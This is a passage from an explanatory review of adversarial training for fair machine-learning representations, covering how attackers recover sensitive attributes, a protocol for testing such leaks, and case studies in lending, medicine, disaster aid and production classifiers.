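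The model's own predictions also reveal more about age group than these attackers recovered. It predicted "big nose" at rates that differed by 22.9 percentage points between younger and older people, so guessing age group from that prediction alone would give a balanced accuracy of about 61%, compared with at most 54% for the attackers that had the whole vector.

The attacks in the last two rows of the table exploit the noise. Averaging 50 independent noisy copies cuts the noise variance to a fiftieth and recovers most of the hidden information. A data owner can prevent this by releasing only one noisy vector per person, but an online service that draws new noise for every request for the same photograph remains vulnerable.

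As in the tests of linear erasure, the type of attacker can matter more than its depth. *FairSplit* (2026) splits an image representation into a fair part and a sensitive part. On features from a frozen CLIP network, a linear attacker recovered the attribute with a balanced accuracy of only 50–64% from the fair part, but a nonlinear attacker recovered it in every setting.

### Why an attacker finds what the discriminator missed

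A new attacker can recover an attribute that the discriminator missed because the encoder learns to defeat one discriminator that keeps changing, while the attacker trains against a fixed encoder. In the small fairness game, Z revealed everyone's sex at a moment when the discriminator could do no better than guess. The tweet experiment fits this explanation well. The attacker had the same architecture as the discriminator and learned from the same tweets, so neither size nor data can account for its better performance. The mouse experiment fits it too, since a linear model succeeded against an encoder that had trained against a much larger network.

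The mouse result may be partly due to how Paul and colleagues chose when to stop training. They kept the version of each model that predicted age best on validation data, regardless of how much it revealed about the sensitive attribute.

A discriminator can also be too small, or be trained on too few examples of some clue. Elazar and Goldberg found rarer words in the tweets that nearly all of their attackers classified correctly than in tweets on which the attackers were split. A word that appears only a few times, mostly in one demographic group's tweets, gives the encoder few chances to learn to hide it. More hidden units in the discriminator don't fix that, which may be why adding them didn't help with race.

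Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers still identified race correctly 58–64% of the time, which ruled out the possibility that the encoder had overfit by hiding race only in the tweets it trained on.

In other cases the attribute is tied to the task, and training cannot completely separate them. Elazar and Goldberg built a version of the sentiment data with equally large classes, but split the racial groups 80 to 20 in one class and 20 to 80 in the other. Anyone who knows a tweet's sentiment in this data can guess its author's group correctly 80% of the time, so an attacker can guess at least as accurately from any representation that predicts sentiment perfectly.

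The attackers were tested on balanced data, where knowing the sentiment does not help in guessing race. The leak was still larger than before, at 73.5% without a discriminator and 60.6% with one. Larger discriminators raised the 60.6% figure to between 64% and 69%, while five discriminators together lowered it to 58.6%. The encoder had therefore learned to use race as a clue to sentiment, and the discriminator only partly undid this.

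Song and Shmatikov suspect that the task and the sensitive attribute are often linked by more than a correlation between their labels. In their data the two were nearly uncorrelated, yet the networks learned to recognise both. There may be no set of features that reveals the gender of a face without also revealing something about race. If so, the encoder can hide race only by making gender harder to predict. Their experiments can't settle this, because a better training method might find features that reveal gender without revealing race.

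### Whether leftover information matters

Decisions can be fair even when S is recoverable from Z, because the task classifier may ignore the traces of S. On COMPAS, Cerrato and colleagues found that the adversarial method made mostly fair decisions at higher fairness strengths even though its representation leaked information about S. A lender that makes only one kind of decision can measure its approval rates directly, so the recovery test hardly matters if it will only ever use that one classifier.

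But those decisions may be fair because the classifier predicts Y badly. Cerrato and colleagues point out that when S and Y are correlated, such a classifier will also treat the groups roughly alike. A better classifier trained on the same vectors could bring back the gap between the groups. Cerrato and colleagues add that simpler methods work at least as well for making one set of decisions fair, so the main reason to choose a fair representation is to share it with other people.

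That was already one of Edwards and Storkey's motives. Once the owner releases the vectors, they can no longer control which classifier others run on them.

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that a deliberate attacker needs sensitive labels for some of the people in the released data and a way to match those labels to the right vectors. Without a shared identifier, the attacker has labels and vectors but no link between them. Song and Shmatikov describe an easier attack. If the attacker can run the encoder on its own labelled data, it can produce as many labelled vectors as it likes without having to match them to people in the release.

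Even a vendor that Madras and colleagues would call "indifferent" can discriminate without trying to recover the sensitive attribute. If traces of sex in Z help predict a new label, ordinary training will use them, even if nobody at the company knows anyone's sex.

### What the test proves, and how to run it

If a new attacker predicts the sensitive attribute for new people better than chance, by more than luck would explain, that proves the representation leaks the attribute. A failed attack doesn't rule out a leak, because a better attacker might succeed. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) uses one symbol for the success rate of a trained attacker and another for that of the best possible attacker. Only the first can be measured directly, but the high-confidence guarantees of Luo and colleagues depend on the second.

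A weak attacker can make a method look good. Song and Shmatikov recovered much more of the sensitive attribute than an earlier study of adversarial training had. They say the earlier study recovered less because it used logistic regression, which was weaker than the discriminator the encoder had already learned to beat.

A careless split between training and test data can make an attacker look more successful than it is. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2027) tested ordinary audio representations of the kind that smart speakers send to the cloud, with no adversarial training. An attacker identified the speaker's gender from one of them with 100% accuracy. But the data had only five speakers, and the same people could appear in both training and test clips. An attacker that recognised the five voices would have scored 100% without learning anything about gender in general,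 so Chhaglani limits the result to those speakers.

A sound test could go as follows:

1. Split the data by person, not by record. Keep the attacker's test people out of the encoder's training data as well, and add a second sample from another source if there is one.
2. Freeze the encoder and give the attacker whatever a recipient would have. If recipients can query the encoder repeatedly, let the attacker average the answers.
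3. Train several kinds of attacker on the protected vectors, including a linear model, decision trees and a network at least as large as the discriminator. *TrustCLIP* (2026), which hides the details of images, is a good model here. It tests frozen features against two types of attacker that played no part in training, and the one that had learned only from unprotected features recovered less than an attacker adapted to the protected ones.
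4. Rescale the inputs, and tune each attacker for balanced accuracy on separate validation people.
5. Check that the same attackers succeed on an encoder trained with λ = 0. If they fail there too, the test can't detect much.
6. Compare the results with shuffled labels, with the discriminator's final score, and with a guess based only on the task classifier's prediction. An attacker that loses to that last guess is too weak.
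7. Test once on the natural mix of people and once within each value of Y, to separate what the task label reveals from what the encoder adds.
8. Repeat everything with several encoder seeds, and report the most successful attacker with a confidence interval.

The test also needs a large sample. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, an attacker's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a true accuracy of 52% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Yet a recipient who based decisions on that attacker's predictions would produce a parity gap of four percentage points.

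## What is known from lending, medicine, aid and production systems

Researchers have trained adversarial models on records from a lender, several hospitals and a flood-damage survey. These records are closer to real-world use than the Adult census data, but the researchers used past cases, so nobody's loan, treatment or aid depended on the results. Companies have published much less about systems in use. As of December 2026, no public study appears to have measured what happened to people after an institution started using an adversarially trained model.

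### Loan applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compares fairness methods on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. Alcarva released the study as a preprint in July 2026, and the journal *Risks* has since published a peer-reviewed version.

One of the study's fairness measures is the *disparate-impact ratio*, the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. For the invented lender that approves 34% of women and 56% of men, it is 0.61. Alcarva's logistic regression had a ratio of 0.67 even though it excluded sensitive attributes. A neural network predicted default better, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but its ratio was lower, at 0.58.

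Adversarial training raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, which is fairer and more accurate than the logistic regression. Reweighting the training records raised the ratio slightly more, to 0.85, and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. If both methods started from the neural network, adversarial training lowered AUC by 2.7 points, more than twice as much as reweighting. Reweighting also did better on the rate of favourable predictions in Chen and colleagues' benchmark tasks.

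The disadvantaged group in this study is "ethno-socioeconomic", so the sensitive attribute combines ethnicity with economic position. That makes it harder to separate unfair treatment from real differences in ability to repay. A lender also observes repayment only for the loans it makes, so historical records cannot fully show how newly approved applicants would have fared.

### Screening patients for COVID-19

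In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to screen emergency patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They trained it on data from Oxford's hospitals, comprising 114,957 visits from before the pandemic and 701 confirmed cases from the first wave. They tested it on 72,223 patients at four groups of English hospitals (NHS trusts), including later patients at Oxford.

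The sensitive attribute was ethnicity, in seven categories. As in Zhang and colleagues' design for equalized odds, the discriminator received the prediction and the true label. Yang and colleagues measured unfairness by the standard deviation of the true and false positive rates across ethnic groups, shown here in percentage points:

| Trust | Patients | True positive rates, without and with discriminator | False positive rates, without and with discriminator |
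|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 22,857 | 3.87, 2.24 | 5.74, 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 4.90, 4.80 | 3.61, 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 9.85, 9.75 | 5.10, 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 9.64, 9.54 | 10.39, 9.70 |

The discriminator lowered AUC by at most 0.01 at any trust, but true positive rates improved substantially only at Oxford, where the training data came from. At the other three trusts, the spread in true positive rates fell by a tenth of a point, far less than chance could produce. Bedfordshire, for example, had 36 Black patients. If they had COVID-19 at the average rate there, about four were infected, and detecting one more of them would have raised the group's true positive rate by about 25 points.

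The hospital affected the results more than the discriminator did. Both models falsely flagged about 18% of uninfected patients at Bedfordshire and 33% to 37% at Portsmouth. Yang and colleagues suggest calibrating the cut-off separately at each site. They also trained a model on pooled data from all four trusts, with the hospital as the sensitive attribute. The spread in true positive rates between hospitals fell from 2.0 to 1.7 points and the spread in false positive rates from 5.3 to 4.8, while the AUC fell from 0.905 to 0.902.

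To help training start in the right direction, they added the ratio L_task / L_disc to the predictor's loss. Differentiating the sum with respect to L_disc shows that the total push towards a higher discriminator loss is

λ + L_task / L_disc²

If both losses are 0.5, the extra term adds 2 to λ. If the discriminator's loss rises to 1.5, it adds only 0.2. The term is therefore largest when the discriminator predicts ethnicity well. Yang and colleagues assume that this is the case at the start of training, but an untrained discriminator that assigns equal probability to seven categories has a loss of 1.95, so the term adds little until the discriminator improves.

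### Detecting glaucoma

Elhabebe and colleagues tested FairEnc, their glaucoma model with one discriminator for four attributes, on a public Harvard dataset of 10,000 retinal images with clinical notes. The notes often state the patient's age, sex and race, so they had a language model write neutral versions and versions with random demographic details, and trained the text encoder to treat these alike. They also penalized mutual information between image vectors and the sensitive attributes.

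Compared with CLIP, the standard image-and-text network it builds on, FairEnc reduced the parity gap by race from 9.7 to 3.2 points, by gender from 3.5 to 2.1 and by language from 10.1 to 7.9, but the gap by ethnicity (Hispanic or not) rose from 5.3 to 7.3. The AUC improved from 0.684 to 0.740. These results come from matching images to text descriptions without training a classifier. When Elhabebe and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the image vectors, the gap by ethnicity fell and the gap by gender rose.

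It is doubtful how much the discriminator contributed. CLIP's average gap over the four attributes was 7.1 points. With the discriminator removed but the other two parts kept, FairEnc's was 6.4. Elhabebe and colleagues tried five weights for the discriminator, with three runs each:

| Weight on the discriminator | Average parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9 ± 2.5 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 9.1 ± 4.1 | 0.686 |
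| 1 | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 9.2 ± 2.6 | 0.710 |
| 10 | 9.7 ± 2.4 | 0.706 |

Only a weight of 1 did better than CLIP, and doubling or halving it made the average gap worse than CLIP's. As in the knowledge-tracing audit, raising the weight did not steadily trade accuracy for fairness. The choice of attributes had equally erratic effects. Training against race, gender and language left a race gap of 20.5 points, while adding ethnicity reduced it to 3.2. Each setting was run three times, so chance could explain much of this variation.

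FairEnc was also tested on 1,158 images from 656 patients in Egypt. Its gender gap was 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 for CLIP, and its age gap was 1.9 points, compared with 4.2, although its training had not targeted age. But its AUC was also lower, at 0.717 compared with 0.751. FairMoE, a rival method with almost the same AUC as FairEnc, also had a gender gap of 1.1 points, so part of the improvement in fairness may come with weaker predictions.

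### Aid after a flood

In *Toward Equitable Recovery*, Yesmin and Akter (2025) applied gradient reversal to aid allocation after the 2022 floods in Bangladesh, which affected 7.2 million people. Their network predicts economic damage in each sub-district, and a priority score for aid combines that prediction with a measure of vulnerability. The sensitive attribute is the district, which has 11 possible values, so the method removes information about places.

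The parity measure was the largest difference between two districts' average predicted damage. It fell from $6.54 million without a discriminator to $3.82 million at λ = 1, while R², the share of the variation in damage that the model explains, fell from 0.811 to 0.784. At λ = 2 the difference was $3.54 million and R² was 0.761.

The dataset of 87 sub-districts is too small to support much. The network has 47,203 parameters but was trained on 70 sub-districts and tested on 17. With 11 districts, most district averages in the test set rest on one or two sub-districts. The figures are also inconsistent. A mean of $8.14 million over 87 sub-districts implies total damage of about $708 million, but the stated total is $405.5 million. In Yesmin and Akter's table of fairness results, the remaining difference in error between the wetland region and the rest is $0.67 million, but their text gives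 the same error for both regions.

The choice of parity as a goal is a more basic problem. Sunamganj district was 94% under water and suffered $159.6 million of the damage. A model with perfect parity would predict the same average damage there as in a district that the flood hardly touched. Yesmin and Akter want to correct for past neglect of poor rural areas, and they warn that the official survey may undercount damage in remote places. But hiding the district does not reveal damage that the survey missed. The average error in the wetlands fell by 17%, according to the text, but it rose by 36% elsewhere.

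Yesmin and Akter describe the ranking as a tool for Bangladesh's disaster ministry. They do not report that anyone distributed aid with it.

### A production classifier at Google

The most detailed company account is Google's *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It studies a production model that predicts whether an item breaks a product's policy. The service acts against items that score above a threshold, so a false positive penalises a user who did nothing wrong.

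In the original linear model, the false positive rate for one group of users was 5.3 times that of everyone else. In a sample scored by human raters, the group had more acceptable items close to the policy's limit, where mistakes are more likely, which explains part of the gap. Beutel and colleagues therefore also compared false positive rates among items with similar ratings. The ratio of 2.62 they later give for the linear model apparently includes this adjustment.

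Replacing the linear model with a one-hidden-layer network lowered the ratio from 2.62 to 1.44, before any fairness training. Adding a discriminator on the hidden layer, trained only on acceptable items, lowered it further to 1.04 and also reduced the group's own false positive rate.

Beutel and colleagues nevertheless pursued another method because the discriminator was sometimes unstable and hard to train reliably. They added a penalty to the task loss:

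λ × |correlation between the prediction and group membership|

They calculate the correlation in each minibatch, among acceptable items only. This requires no second network trained against the classifier. The ratio was 1.05, almost the same as with the discriminator. They acknowledge that a low correlation does not guarantee equal false positive rates.

For a second group of users, a model with penalties for both groups reached a ratio of 1.11. The group's false positive rate did not fall, so the ratio can only have improved because the model made more false positive errors for everyone else.

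Google withheld the absolute rates, so a ratio of 1.44 could mean 14.4% against 10% or 0.144% against 0.1%, and the number of people affected would be very different. Beutel and colleagues also do not report what users experienced after any change to the live service.

### A public audit of a lender

Upstart, a US lending platform, uses machine learning and data on applicants' education to approve and price loans. After two advocacy groups raised concerns about discrimination, they and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Its reports evaluate a model used on real applicants. They are relevant to adversarial training because they address how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model, regardless of how the model is trained.

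Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) treats a disparate-impact ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to require a search for a fairer alternative. This threshold is stricter than the common "four-fifths" rule of thumb, and both of Alcarva's improved models would fall below it. Upstart's ratio was below 0.90 for Black applicants. Women and Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but their ratios were above 0.90. A year earlier, Hispanic applicants had been at an advantage.

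The monitor found an alternative to Upstart's model that would probably have been viable and narrowed the gap for Black applicants. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended repeating the search on the new one. A company that frequently changes its model needs to retrain and retest an adversarial system just as often.

Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed on how accurate a fairer alternative model has to be. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the monitor argues that any model's future performance is uncertain, so an alternative should be acceptable if its accuracy falls within the current model's likely range. Upstart objected that this would compromise accuracy too much. The monitor replied that lenders may rarely adopt a fairer model if it must match the old one exactly.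 Measured accuracy commonly falls slightly as λ rises, so this dispute could decide whether lenders are allowed, or required, to use adversarial training. Upstart offered an alternative model, but the monitor did not validate Upstart's claims about it.

### What the toolkits provide

Two free software packages make the method easy to try. One of them, IBM's AIF360, includes a version in which the discriminator works from the model's predictions instead of its representation. Its documentation describes the result as a fair classifier because the predictions contain nothing that the discriminator can exploit. That claim holds at most for the discriminator used in training, and the recovery tests show how much a new one can find. AIF360's default weight on the discriminator is 0.1. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult, λ = 0.1 left the parity gap unchanged, though the two scales may differ.

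Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, a user guide to an implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method, warns that training can diverge, gradients can vanish, and the model can undergo *mode collapse*, in which it gives nearly everyone the same prediction. The guide recommends small learning rates that decrease during training, networks with one hidden layer, and frequent checks on validation data.

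The guide's first example shows why. On the Adult dataset, the model predicts a low income for 98% of the women and 48% of the men, a gap of 49 points. The true shares are about 89% and 69%, so the model, which was trained for parity, more than doubled the gap in the data. The guide calls this a large disparity and then discusses tuning.

After tuning, the gap in the user guide is 12.7 points, in the opposite direction from before. It is 3.3 points in Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*, a separate page that uses the same random seed and nearly the same code. This second model is 80.6% accurate, but it predicts a high income for only 9% of people, although 24% have one. These figures imply that it finds only about 28% of the high earners. To guard against mode collapse, the code requires the share of positive predictions to stay between 1% and 99%, which this model easily satisfies.

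Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, reviewed the documentation of both packages. They found that readers need advanced knowledge of the field to work out whether the adversarial methods guarantee fairness. They also cite practitioners' complaints that such documentation is often incomplete or too technical.

### Getting labels for the sensitive attribute

A discriminator cannot learn to predict race or sex without examples of people whose race or sex is known. In Fairlearn, the user must supply the sensitive attribute when fitting the model, and the first batch of data must include every group. The trained model can make predictions without the attribute, which suits an institution that knows it for past cases but is not allowed to use it for new ones.

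Many institutions don't have the sensitive attribute even for past cases. At Google, too few users shared their demographics to check combinations of groups, and people who volunteer this information may differ from those who don't. In the COVID-19 data, ethnicity was "not stated" for 12% of the pre-pandemic patients used in training and 22% of the patients at Portsmouth. Yang and colleagues kept "not stated" as a separate category, so the discriminator partly learned to predict whether ethnicity had been recorded.

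Upstart's monitor had to estimate applicants' protected characteristics, and left out American Indian and multiracial applicants because its estimates for them were too unreliable. If two groups are the same size and a random 20% of each is misclassified, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 12. A discriminator can still learn from such labels, but it needs data on about 2.8 times as many people to detect the weaker signal. Errors that are not random do more harm. If race is estimated partly from a person's address, the encoder may learn to hide the neighbourhood while leaving other traces of race in place.

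The law restricts both the collection and the use of these labels. Relman Colfax wrote in March 2024 that lenders in the United States generally may not use a protected characteristic, or a close proxy for one, as a variable in a credit model. An encoder that never receives S as an input avoids that prohibition, but this does not settle whether a lender may collect S for training. DRAF's predictor would not comply because it takes the sensitive attributes as inputs. The monitor found no evidence that any single input to Upstart's model was a close proxy for race or sex, but its test could not detect proxies that the model forms by combining inputs, which a discriminator is meant to detect.

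The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, process data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when other data would not be enough, and under strict safeguards. France's financial supervisor, the ACPR (2026), notes that older financial rules often protect customers by having firms refrain from lending or selling to them, whereas the AI Act puts more emphasis on the risk of excluding people. It also stresses that a disparity between groups is not necessarily discrimination. Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic keep revising these rules, so a lender needs to check the current text before collecting sensitive data.

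Some methods need few sensitive-attribute labels or none. Qi and colleagues trained an encoder using the sensitive attribute for 5% of the training images, and Lahoti and colleagues learned weights without attribute labels, though for a different goal. But an institution with no labels cannot measure its own parity gap, so it would not know whether either method had worked.
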